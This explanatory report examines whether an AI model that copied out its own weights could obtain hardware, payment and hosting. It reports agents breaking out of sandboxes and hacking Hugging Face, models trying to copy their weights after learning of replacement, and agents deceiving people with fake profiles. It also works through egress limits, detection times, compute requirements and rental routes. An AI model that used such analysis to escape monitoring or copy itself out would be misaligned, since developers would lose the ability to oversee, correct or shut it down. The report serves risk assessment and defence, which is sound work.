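# Could an AI model that copied itself out obtain computing power, payment and hosting on its own?

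## What a model would need to run outside its developer's control

An AI model self-exfiltrates when it copies its own weights, without permission, to machines its developer does not control. Weights, or parameters, are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. Self-exfiltration has long been a worry in AI safety because a developer cannot monitor, retrain or switch off a copy on somebody else's computer.

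A model that had copied itself out would need a machine to run on and money to pay for it for as long as it kept running. It would also have to deal with the companies that own the machines, which often want to know who their customers are. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, uses the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the wider ability of an AI system to gain resources, run copies of itself and cope with obstacles, all without human help. The researchers worked in the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. That team later became METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

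### From a file of weights to a working agent

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Inference software loads the model's weights into the memory of one or more GPUs, the processors on which large models usually run. It then takes in text (the prompt) and produces a continuation, one fragment at a time.

A model outputs only text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. Older papers often call this "scaffolding". A model and its harness together make an agent. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude models of 2023, and all four ran on the same loop. The harness sends the model a prompt with a goal and a list of permitted actions. The model may write out its reasoning, then writes the action it has chosen, such as a command to run or a web page to open. The harness carries out the action, adds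 it and its result to the prompt, and sends the prompt back to the model for the next step.

The model's weights do not change while the agent works. The harness's record holds whatever the agent learns during a run, so a copy of the weights alone would not include it. The model, the harness and the agent's commands can also run on different computers. In these tests, the harness called a model that OpenAI or Anthropic ran on its own servers, while the agent's commands ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from both. Such an agent could gain access to many machines without its weights leaving the developer's servers.

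A model needs more than its weights to run. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from Palisade Research, treats a copy as having three components: weights, harness and prompt. Without a harness and a prompt, an installed model would sit idle, waiting for input. The agents in the study also had to install inference software on the receiving machine and start it. The study scored finding the model files, transferring them and starting the server as separate milestones, and counted a run as successful only when the new copy answered requests. A stricter criterion, scored separately, required the copy to launch an agent of its own.

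"Self-replication" can be a loose description of what happened in the same study. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had no access to their own weights, which stayed with Anthropic and OpenAI. In those runs the agent installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download). The runs therefore tested whether an agent can set up a working model on another machine, not whether Claude or GPT could copy itself out.

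### Four events that news reports run together

In the summer of 2026, several AI agents did things on the internet that their developers had not intended, and "escape" became the usual word for it. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* applies the word to agents that left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to a test. One commentator quoted in Fortune (2026) thinks that talk of systems "going rogue" carries a lot of risk, because in Anthropic's case the agents were doing what people had told them to do. "Escape" also covers at least four different events, which differ in where the model's weights end up.

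Developers usually test an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to limit what it can touch. The agent can reach the internet by breaking out of the sandbox, or it may already have access. The blogger thezvi points out in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that OpenAI's model repeatedly found ways out of its sandboxes, whereas a miscommunication had left Anthropic's model with open internet access from the start.

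Breaking into another organisation's system is different from a breakout, and an agent can do it with or without breaking out first. The victim faces the same problem as if a human hacker had broken in. Here too, the model is still running on its developer's hardware, so the developer can stop the intrusion by ending the run once it notices.

An unauthorised copy could also run inside the developer's own data centre. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of untrustworthy models, defines a "rogue deployment" as one in which the safety measures are absent, and separates internal from external deployments. In an internal deployment, a model doing engineering work on a computer that holds its own weights might start a second, unmonitored instance of itself. That instance could use anything from a few GPUs for an hour to most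 of a data centre. Redwood thinks this might be much harder to prevent than the weights being copied out, since no large file has to leave the network. It would be easier to end, though at some expense, because the developer knows where the data centre is and can shut it all down.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* uses "rogue deployment" a little differently, for a set of agents running autonomously "without human knowledge or permission". If an employee secretly ran a model with the safeguards off, that would be a rogue deployment in Redwood's sense but presumably not in METR's. METR had access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. That conclusion covers mid-February to mid-March 2026, and METR expected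 the situation to change within months. It also concerns only copies on the developer's premises, where electricity, hardware and hosting are already available.

The remaining event is the only one in which the weights leave the developer's network and run elsewhere. This is self-exfiltration followed by what Redwood calls a rogue external deployment, and the developer can no longer shut the model down.

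*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, October 2026) uses similar categories: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. The first two have happened, while Sourbut writes that the last two "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby". The incidents of 2026 are therefore evidence about some of the skills a copied-out model would use, but none of them involved such a model.

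### The chain of requirements

To run outside its developer's control, a model would have to copy its weights out of the developer's network. It would need access to hardware with enough memory to hold them, which normally means an account with the company that owns the hardware. It would also need money for the initial and ongoing bills. Finally, it would have to keep its hosting even though the provider, the developer and perhaps the police might want to shut it down.

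Researchers divide the requirements in different ways. Kinniment and colleagues' definition has four parts: making money, using money or other resources to obtain more computing power, installing weights and harness on new systems (and making improvements), and recognising when a strategy has failed and adopting another. They deliberately left out exfiltrating the weights because they wanted a threshold that would still be informative if somebody had leaked or stolen them. RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, includes exfiltration. According to Air and colleagues, it has separate tasks for obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, deploying onto computing hardware and persisting there, and scores each of these four domains separately.

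It is hard to predict from a model's scores on separate steps whether it could complete the whole chain. If a hypothetical model had an 80% chance of success at each of five independent steps, it would complete all five about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). With a second independent try at each step, its chance per step would rise to 96%, and its chance of completing all five to about 82%. This is why the ability to notice a failure and try something else belongs in the definition, and why an end-to-end test, in which one agent must complete every step in sequence, is more informative than a list of sub-scores. Real steps are not independent, and some allow no second try. For example, a developer that catches one attempt to copy out the weights will be watching for the next.

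Some routes skip some of the steps. The table compares renting servers with using machines without the owner's permission, and shows what changes if a smaller open-weight model runs instead.

| Requirement | Renting servers | Using machines without permission | Running a smaller open-weight model instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights out | Needed | Needed | Not needed, since the weights are already public |
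| Hardware | Needed | Needed | Needed, but with less memory |
| Account or other access | An account, perhaps with an identity check | Unauthorised access in place of an account | Depends on whether the machine is rented |
| Money | Needed for as long as the copy runs | Not needed for hosting | Less, if the machine is rented |
| Continued hosting | Lasts while the provider accepts the customer and the bills get paid | Lasts until the owner notices and acts | Depends on whether the machine is rented |

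A copy that rents computing power needs an account and a way to pay. Using machines without permission avoids both, but the owners have good reason to remove the copy. It also narrows the choice of machines, because most computers lack the hardware a large model needs.

The smaller model can be combined with either of the other routes, and it removes the step on which developers spend the most effort. Air and colleagues saw a version of this in a minority of successful runs, when the agent downloaded the public Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine it was working on, although nobody had suggested it. The model now running is then a different one, so whether this counts as a model "running itself" is partly a matter of definition. If a frontier model started up a weaker successor, that successor would have to earn the money and keep the hosting with less ability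 than the model that launched it, which would affect the chance that the arrangement lasts.

In a borderline case, only the harness moves. The harness is a small program with some text files, so it is easy to copy, and the copy can keep calling a model that a company runs on its own servers. Because the copy depends on that company for every step, it is not a model outside its developer's control in the sense meant here.

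### No legal identity

A model is not a legal person. It cannot sign a contract, hold a passport or own a company, and it has no name or address of its own. An account with a cloud company is a contract, and the company may run a know-your-customer check, which verifies the customer's identity through documents, payment details or other evidence. A bank account must be held by a person or a registered company. Most paid work also requires one, because the client wants someone who can send an invoice, receive payment and, if necessary, be sued. A cryptocurrency wallet does not need a legal owner, but a seller who accepts cryptocurrency may still ask who is buying. A host that becomes suspicious can close the account, and the model could not take it to court.

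A model would have to open any account in another person's name or an invented one. The agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested often failed to create accounts with web services such as email providers, so the researchers supplied the credentials for most tasks. They gave the agent an email account and a debit card for a simulated phishing task (an attempt to obtain a password by a deceptive email), and an Amazon cloud account for tasks that involved setting up or fine-tuning a model. This was sensible if the aim was to measure other skills, but success on those tasks doesn't show whether an agent could have obtained the accounts or the card itself.

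### Two senses of "on its own"

In the strict sense, a model keeps itself running on its own if no human helps at any stage. This means nobody lends it an account, passes an identity check for it, or does a job it cannot do.

In the loose sense, people may help the model, provided it hired or deceived them. They might take on a small paid job for an anonymous client, or believe that the person writing to them is human. Such help is plausible. One task in the 2023 tests was to count the dogs in a picture, which the language models of the time could not see, and the researchers expected that an agent might succeed by delegating the job to a human. More recently, agents in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, created fake profiles, according to Fortune. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that the agents tried to trick people into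 inserting malware into an open-source software project.

The answer to a question can depend on which of the two senses is used. A check that asks for a live human face might stop a model in the strict sense but only delay it in the loose sense, which allows it to involve people. Each person it involves, however, may become suspicious, ask for more money or tell others.

A case in which a human knowingly sets out to run the copy falls outside both senses. A thief with stolen weights, for example, would supply the hardware, identity and money, so the model would have obtained nothing. Experiments can fall outside too, though less obviously. In one demonstration by Air and colleagues, an agent copied itself across a chain of machines from a single prompt, and no human intervened after the start. But the researchers had rented every machine, fitted each with a suitable GPU, and put a deliberately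 vulnerable web application on each target.

### Ability and inclination

Air and colleagues distinguish capability, whether a model could do all this, from propensity, whether it would try, and say that they measure capability. Their agents copied themselves because the prompt told them to, and their success rates exclude runs in which the model refused. Kinniment and colleagues went further and edited refusals out. When a model wrote that it could not complete a task, a human overseer replaced the sentence with one saying that it would make a plan, then let the model continue. They wanted to know what the agents could do, "rather than their inclination to do so".

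Evidence on whether models are inclined to run outside their developers' control is mixed, and much of it comes from scenarios that researchers built to provoke the behaviour. Air and colleagues cite two such studies. In one, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a suitable computer cluster. In the other, frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an external server after learning that they would be replaced. Outside artificial scenarios, METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes agents that routinely deceived or overreached to finish a hard task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

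This section covers ability rather than inclination. A low inclination would be reassuring about a model as its developer trained it, but inclination is easier to change than ability. Kinniment and colleagues note that people who obtained the weights could fine-tune the model (train it further) towards the limits of what it can do. They also warn that a test of ability sets no upper bound, because it measures one agent with one harness, and somebody may later build a better agent from the same weights.

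## File size and network monitoring as barriers to copying the weights out

To run elsewhere, a model would first have to copy its weights, a very large file, to another machine. Developers can slow large transfers and monitor for them, so the size of the weights helps prevent copying. How much it helps depends on the size of the file, the speed of the connection and how soon somebody notices the transfer.

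### The size of the file

Weights are a long list of numbers, so the size of the file comes from a simple multiplication:

file size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The second factor depends on how precisely the developer stores each number, and is typically one or two bytes per parameter. A model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes at one byte each and 10 terabytes at two bytes each.

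Developers of the leading closed models generally keep their parameter counts secret, so the figure of 5 trillion is an outside estimate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, writes that some frontier models are "thought to have upwards of 5 trillion parameters", but gives no source. The research organisation RAND (2024) also put frontier models in the terabytes and expected them to grow, but its estimate for GPT-4 came from a podcast interview. Any particular model could be several times smaller or larger than 5 terabytes, and transfer times would change in proportion.

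Many open-weight models are much smaller. The largest one that Air and colleagues used in Palisade's replication tests has 122 billion parameters and takes up about 119 gigabytes, or about one byte per parameter. The hypothetical frontier model is about 42 times as large.

### How long a transfer takes

Network speeds are usually given in bits per second, and a byte has eight bits:

transfer time in seconds = file size in bytes × 8 ÷ bandwidth in bits per second

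Five terabytes is 40 trillion bits. Transferring that much data takes about 11 hours at 1 gigabit per second, the speed of a fast office connection, and about 46 days at 10 megabits per second.

| Bandwidth | 5 terabytes | 119 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 67 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 11 hours | 16 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 4.6 days | 2.6 hours |
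| 10 megabits per second | 46 days | 26 hours |

These times assume that the connection runs at full speed without interruption, so a real transfer would take somewhat longer. But large data centres often have links of 100 gigabits per second or more, and at that speed 5 terabytes would take less than seven minutes. Size alone is therefore not much of a barrier on the networks that host frontier models, unless the developer deliberately limits outbound bandwidth.

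For a while, file size was also an obstacle for the agents themselves. Transfers that timed out were among the usual causes of late failures in Palisade's tests. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, found the model files in 35 runs but copied them across in only 8. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, copied them in all 35 runs in which it found them. It would be unwise to rely on agents failing at long transfers, although this test involved 119 gigabytes on a laboratory network with nobody trying to stop the copying, so it is weak evidence about whether agents could move terabytes out of a guarded network.

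### How egress limits and traffic alerts work

A company can control egress, the data leaving its network, with rate limits and alerts, which work best together. A rate limit caps how much data can leave a given environment per second, regardless of who is sending it. An alert notifies the security team, or automatically blocks the connection, when outgoing traffic looks unusual for that environment.

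The rate limit gives defenders time to respond to an alert. The most data that can leave before anyone reacts is the rate multiplied by the time it takes to notice. Defenders want that amount to be smaller than the file, because part of a weights file is generally not a working model.

Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant, which found that companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. A developer that slow would have to limit outgoing data to about 46 megabits per second to keep a 5-terabyte file from getting out before it detected the intrusion. For a 119-gigabyte file, the limit would be about 1.1 megabits per second, which would disrupt a lot of ordinary work. If the developer could reliably react within an hour, it could allow about 11 gigabits per second for the larger file and 260 megabits per second for the smaller. A frontier developer presumably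 watches its weights more closely than the median company watches its network, though no developer has published its detection time.

Network monitoring works well against the copying of large files because most legitimate traffic is small by comparison. A thousand-word chatbot answer is about six kilobytes of text, so 5 terabytes equals some 800 million such answers. A large company sends out a lot of data in total, so it makes more sense to limit outgoing data from each environment that holds weights than from the company as a whole.

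A model's weights are a single, very large digital object. Most secrets are much smaller; a password, for example, is a few bytes long. RAND notes that a model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, is so much smaller than the weights that an engineer could carry it out in their head. Anyone running a copy would need the architecture too, although RAND thinks it might be possible to infer it from the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) makes a similar comparison between weights and the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, which are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and some of which a brief conversation could give away.

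An egress limit also doesn't require the developer to work out who is sending the data or why. It applies equally to a foreign spy, a careless employee and a model. This is particularly useful against self-exfiltration, because a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning might misjudge its intentions.

Disconnecting the weights from the internet altogether is difficult for a company that sells access to its model because, as RAND points out, customers expect the model to be available online at all times. RAND suggests restricting what can be done with the weights instead. Most uses require a model's output but not the ability to read the whole file, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that runs the model and resists copying.

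### What developers have published

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stricter protections it introduced in May 2025 for the release of Claude Opus 4. They include more than 100 new security controls, many of which were already standard practice at other security-conscious organisations. Anthropic considered its limits on egress bandwidth more unusual and called them experimental. These limits restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block the traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is copying a model.

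In its announcement, Anthropic called these controls "preliminary". It expected the limits to eventually become low enough to make it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. So in May 2025 the company did not think the limits were that low yet. It didn't disclose the limit or say when it would be low enough. There are good reasons for keeping the number secret, but without it outsiders can't do the calculation above for Anthropic's network.

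To set limits on outbound data, Anthropic's staff first had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why. Anthropic says this also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. The company thought it might eventually have to keep weights on "airgapped" networks, which have no connection to the outside, and described the limits as a step in that direction.

Other controls are meant to stop an attacker from reaching the file. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person, and the permission expires automatically. An agent that took over one employee's account should therefore still be unable to open the weights. The public history of Anthropic's safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) also lists plans from October 2024 for research tools that work without direct access to the weights, and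 for decoys, including fake model weights, that reveal an intruder who touches them.

It is less clear how much of this was designed to guard against the model itself. Anthropic's list of attackers for the 2025 standard consists of people: hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, state hackers using untargeted methods, and "basic" insiders, meaning employees without access to the systems that process weights. The list omitted sophisticated insiders, who have that access or can request it. Until that month, according to Anthropic, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state.

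An AI agent doing engineering work inside the company could resemble the insiders that the standard leaves out. It may have legitimate credentials, know the systems well and work on machines close to the weights. In 2025, Anthropic was already using Claude to help review routine code changes in the repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure, mainly for less sensitive files. Unlike a human insider, an agent can be switched off and have everything it does logged by the developer, but a standard for human thieves can't be used to judge whether an agent poses more or less risk overall.

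Anthropic does treat the two subjects as connected. Its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 deals with harm caused largely by the model's own actions, not by people misusing it. The report includes a section on the security of the model's weights alongside sections on monitoring what the model does. Anthropic also rewrote its safety policy that month. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, provides for a published roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, with external review.

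OpenAI's recent publications put more emphasis on containing agents. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several layers of protection: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model internally, and further safeguards once the public can use it. These measures apply earlier than an egress limit, since an agent that stays in its sandbox never gets near the place where the company stores its weights. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also says that governments should require developers, and the separate companies that host and run models, to secure the systems they control.

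### RAND's security levels as a yardstick

Companies describe their security in their own terms, which makes comparison difficult. The most widely used common scale comes from RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists, and asked them how feasible various attacks would be for attackers with different resources. The published scores are rough averages of their answers, which sometimes differed significantly.

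Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report on protecting model weights, summarises the report in *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND identified 38 distinct ways of attacking weights and defined five security levels, each intended to hold off a more capable attacker. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that a company at level 1 can defend itself against amateurs, level 3 is for cybercrime syndicates and insider threats, and level 5 is for a company that a nation state has made a priority target.

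*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report from early December 2026, which said outside security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Their defences might well work against criminals, but not against highly skilled hackers working for a government.

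Some of the evidence for the rating is thin. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and adds that Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This objection is fair because outsiders cannot see many of the most important controls.

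But Anthropic's own position is similar. According to Faisal, the company said in its August 2026 risk report that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers using previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer, including itself, was secure enough against them, and that it was investing heavily to change this. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether Anthropic is at level 3 or slightly below it. Nobody involved places either company at level 4 or 5.

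According to Mehta, Rosen listed improvements that would raise the rating: isolating systems from external networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting employees' access to sensitive information, all of which could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

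The scale was built around human attackers. A rating at or near level 3 would be reassuring if the model had roughly the skill of a criminal gang and started from outside, but it may start from inside, and AI is already changing what small groups can do. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI. Getting into a company's systems falls far short of getting its weights out, and in this case people chose the targets. Still, the case suggests that skills RAND associated with well-resourced attackers in 2024 may not stay scarce.

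### Would anybody notice the transfer?

Security experts who spoke to the press after Palisade's study thought the size of modern models was the main practical obstacle. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports their view that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, contrasted this with a traditional computer worm, which is small enough to copy itself almost unnoticed. He thought it was "not currently feasible" for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate itself, because of the resources it would need.

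Air and colleagues had already acknowledged in the study that a large transfer is a detectable signal. But they noted that companies working with AI models routinely move them between machines, so an alert for every large file would mostly produce false alarms. They also stressed that each replication in their tests took 30 to 60 minutes, far less than the 10 days a typical company needs to detect an intruder.

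Both sides can be right, because they have different networks in mind. On an ordinary company's network, sending 119 gigabytes to a server that has never received such a large file would stand out if anyone was monitoring the traffic. At a company that rents out GPUs, it might be routine. Palisade's argument is therefore strongest for open-weight models spreading between machines that already do AI work. The developer's egress limits are irrelevant in that case, because the weights are already public.

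Engineers at a frontier developer regularly move terabytes of weights within its network as they save new versions and load them onto servers, so an unusual internal copy could be hard to spot. Far fewer transfers of that size should leave the network, and most of those should go to a short list of known destinations, so an alert about an outgoing transfer ought to be much more informative than one about an internal transfer.

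A fast connection also helps less when the network limits and monitors outgoing traffic. The 30-to-60-minute figure is for a 119-gigabyte file on an uncapped connection. With a cap of 100 megabits per second, the frontier-sized file in the table would take more than four days to transfer, and an alert could go off in the first few minutes.

### When limits fail, and when there is more than one copy

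No security control covers every route out and works as intended all the time, though everything above assumes that these limits do. Exceptions accumulate because people need to get work done. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the tasks still ahead of it in 2025, which is normal work for a security team.

Controls on AI agents failed in practice in 2026. According to OpenAI, the models that broke out of its sandboxes and into Hugging Face also compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure. The incident is only indirect evidence about copying weights out, because the sandboxes were meant to contain agents, not to stop weights from leaving the network. But it shows that a model can move from a test environment into the developer's own systems, which brings it closer to the weights.

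A mistake can open network access just as an attack can. In tests that Anthropic reported in July, its models had internet access because another company's evaluation environment was misconfigured, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). No weights moved in this case either, but someone has to set an egress limit correctly and keep it correct as the network changes.

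The risk grows with the number of places that hold the weights. A developer may run its model in several data centres, some owned by cloud companies, and each site has its own staff, network connections and configuration. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent security controls, including separate approval for access and tests by outside hackers. The speaker in *Security* says developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' hardware and laptops, though this is becoming less common. A tight limit on a data centre's outgoing traffic doesn't protect those copies.

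If, hypothetically, each site had an independent 2% chance per year of a failure serious enough to let the weights out, a developer with one site would face a 2% annual risk, and one with five sites about 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵). The sites are not independent, since the same software flaw or stolen credentials could affect several at once. That would make a failure at one or more of the five sites less likely than 9.6%, but it would also mean that the best-guarded site shares weaknesses with the others.

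Developers have already lost control of weights in this way. RAND counted at least one known case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Its examples are a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Neither model copied itself, but the developer is left in much the same position whoever makes the copy, because better security for its remaining copies cannot recover the leaked one.

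## The hardware needed to run a copy, and how available it is

A cheap hard drive can store the weights of a frontier model, but running the model takes dozens of GPUs. Cloud companies rent GPUs by the hour, so a model that had copied itself out could rent them instead of buying them. It would need to get enough GPUs at once, with fast connections between them, and keep paying for them.

### Why the weights have to fit in GPU memory

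A model produces text one token at a time, and a token is often a word or part of a word. For each token, the GPUs read the model's weights from memory and multiply the numbers that represent the text so far by them. With only one user, reading the weights usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

GPUs have their own memory, which is much faster than a disk. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes and reads it at about 4.8 terabytes per second. Thirty-six H200s holding 5 terabytes of weights between them could read every weight once in about 0.03 seconds. A fast solid-state drive, which reads about 10 gigabytes per second, would need more than eight minutes. At that speed, a thousand-word answer would take over a week.

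Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token. Palisade's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, for example, uses about 10 billion of its 122 billion weights per token. This saves a lot of reading and arithmetic but little memory, because the next token may need different weights. A 5-terabyte model that used the same fraction would still spend about 40 seconds per token reading from the drive.

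The weights also have to share the memory with the work in progress. Inference software stores intermediate results for every token in the prompt, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them each time it adds a new one. The size of this store, the key-value cache, depends on the model's design:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

A key-value head is one of the parallel parts of a layer that draw on earlier text. An illustrative model with 100 layers, eight such heads per layer, 128 numbers in each key and each value, and two bytes per number would need about 0.41 megabytes of cache per token. A prompt of 100,000 tokens would take up 41 gigabytes. Some newer designs compress the cache considerably, but agents still tend to need a large one because the harness adds every action and result to the prompt.

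### Five servers for 5 terabytes

The minimum number of GPUs is the size of the weights divided by the memory of one GPU, rounded up:

5,000 gigabytes ÷ 141 gigabytes = 35.5, so 36 GPUs

A standard AI server contains eight GPUs. Four servers have only 32 GPUs, too few to hold the model, so it needs five. Their 40 GPUs have 5,640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 640 gigabytes after loading the weights. In the illustrative design, that would fit about 15 agents with 100,000-token prompts, and somewhat fewer in practice because the inference software needs memory too.

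The 5-terabyte figure is based on one byte per parameter. At two bytes each, the weights would fill 71 GPUs, or nine servers. At half a byte, they would fit on 18 GPUs, or three servers, though storing parameters at such low precision usually reduces the model's accuracy somewhat. Newer GPUs also have more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, so 18 of them could hold the full 5 terabytes.

When a model spans many GPUs, the GPUs have to exchange results as they work. One way to divide a model is to give each GPU a slice of every layer. The GPUs then have to combine their results about twice per layer, or about 200 times per token in a model with 100 layers. Inside a server, special links complete each exchange in a tiny fraction of a millisecond. Over an ordinary internet connection with a delay of 20 milliseconds, the exchanges alone would take about four seconds per token.

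Operators can instead give each server a block of consecutive layers. The servers then pass results along only a few times per token, so the links between them can be slower. Operators often combine the two methods, slicing layers within a server and dividing blocks of layers between servers. In either case, the model stops if one of the five servers drops out, unless a spare is ready. So 40 single GPUs in 40 different places would be a poor substitute for five connected servers with the same total memory.

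Much smaller models avoid these problems. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on two H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The weights take up about 119 of the 160 gigabytes. A newer and smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran on a single A100, an older GPU that also has 80 gigabytes. They put the rent at $5–8 an hour for the two H100s and $1–2 for the A100. They acknowledge that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and substantially more hardware.

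### Rental prices in late 2026

GPU rental prices rose for much of 2026 and began falling towards the end of the year. Nebius, a cloud company that specialises in AI, raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia GPU models by 17% to 21% from 1 October, according to Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026). That month, Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (2026) described bitter rivals forming alliances and executives stepping in personally to secure computing power.

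By late November, sellers were cutting prices. SpaceX, which rents out GPUs in its AI data centres, lowered its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's current generation, from about $15 to $10–12 per GPU per hour. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports this from an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. It also cites figures from Ornn, which compiles an index of actual rental deals. Rental prices had fallen 24% for the B300 since mid-October, and 16% for the H200 and about 9% for the B200 since early November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply".

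These cuts reversed only part of the earlier rise. The data firm Silicon Data found that renting a B200 without a long contract cost 28% more in November than in May, according to the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体 (*11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*). Prices rose by 22% for 12-month contracts and 14% for 24-month contracts. Rents rose much less for older chips such as the H100 and A100, which run small open-weight models well.

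EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that renting an H100 in mid-October cost $2.74 an hour according to an index of completed deals, while the median of 36 advertised offers was $3.53. At those prices, two H100s would have cost between $5.48 and $7.06 an hour, within the range that Air and colleagues gave in May.

Parekh gives a market rate of $6.53 an hour for the H200, the GPU in the 5-terabyte example. SpaceX was offering a large batch for early 2027 at about $5 an hour. The table applies the $6.53 rate to the two larger models. The third row uses DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024 with 671 billion parameters, as an example of a model that fills most of one server.

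| Model | Weights | Hardware | Approximate rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27–54 GB | One A100 | $1–2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 119 GB | Two H100s | $5–8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 GB | Eight H200s | $52 |
| Hypothetical frontier model | 5,000 GB | Forty H200s | $261 |

The hypothetical frontier model would cost roughly $190,000 a month, at least 130 times as much per hour as the smallest model. This estimate is rough because the gap between the hourly prices of the H200 ($6.53) and the H100 ($2.74) probably reflects different dates and kinds of contract as well as different hardware. The H200 has about three-quarters more memory but is otherwise similar. At the October price for completed deals, 64 H100s would have cost about $175 an hour and held the weights with only 120 gigabytes to spare.

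### What a new customer can rent

Rental prices are a poor guide to whether a particular customer can get a machine. A provider may have no GPUs available at its list price, or may reserve them for customers who have signed long contracts. New customers then have to wait, pay more or look elsewhere.

Large cloud companies also set quotas, which cap how many machines of each type an account can run. The quota for powerful GPUs is often zero or very low on a new account, and the customer has to ask for an increase. Companies do this because GPUs are scarce and a new customer could run up a large bill and not pay it. An account with a history of paid bills normally gets a higher quota. Smaller GPU clouds may let a new customer start a single machine straight away, subject to any identity checks.

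One GPU is a routine purchase. Forty GPUs in five connected servers are harder to get, because a provider must have them all free at the same time and in the same place. Customers who want that many often have to talk to sales staff, commit to a minimum period or pay something in advance. Those conditions would be a greater obstacle to a model with no legal identity or credit history than to a new company.

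Forty GPUs is still a small order by industry standards. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said in late November that deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, while some tightly connected clusters were becoming more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has an interest in presenting demand as strong, but the price cut that SemiAnalysis found for small clusters fits his claim about smaller deployments. SpaceX's smaller customers had been paying at least a quarter more than large ones such as Anthropic and Google, and the cut removed that difference.

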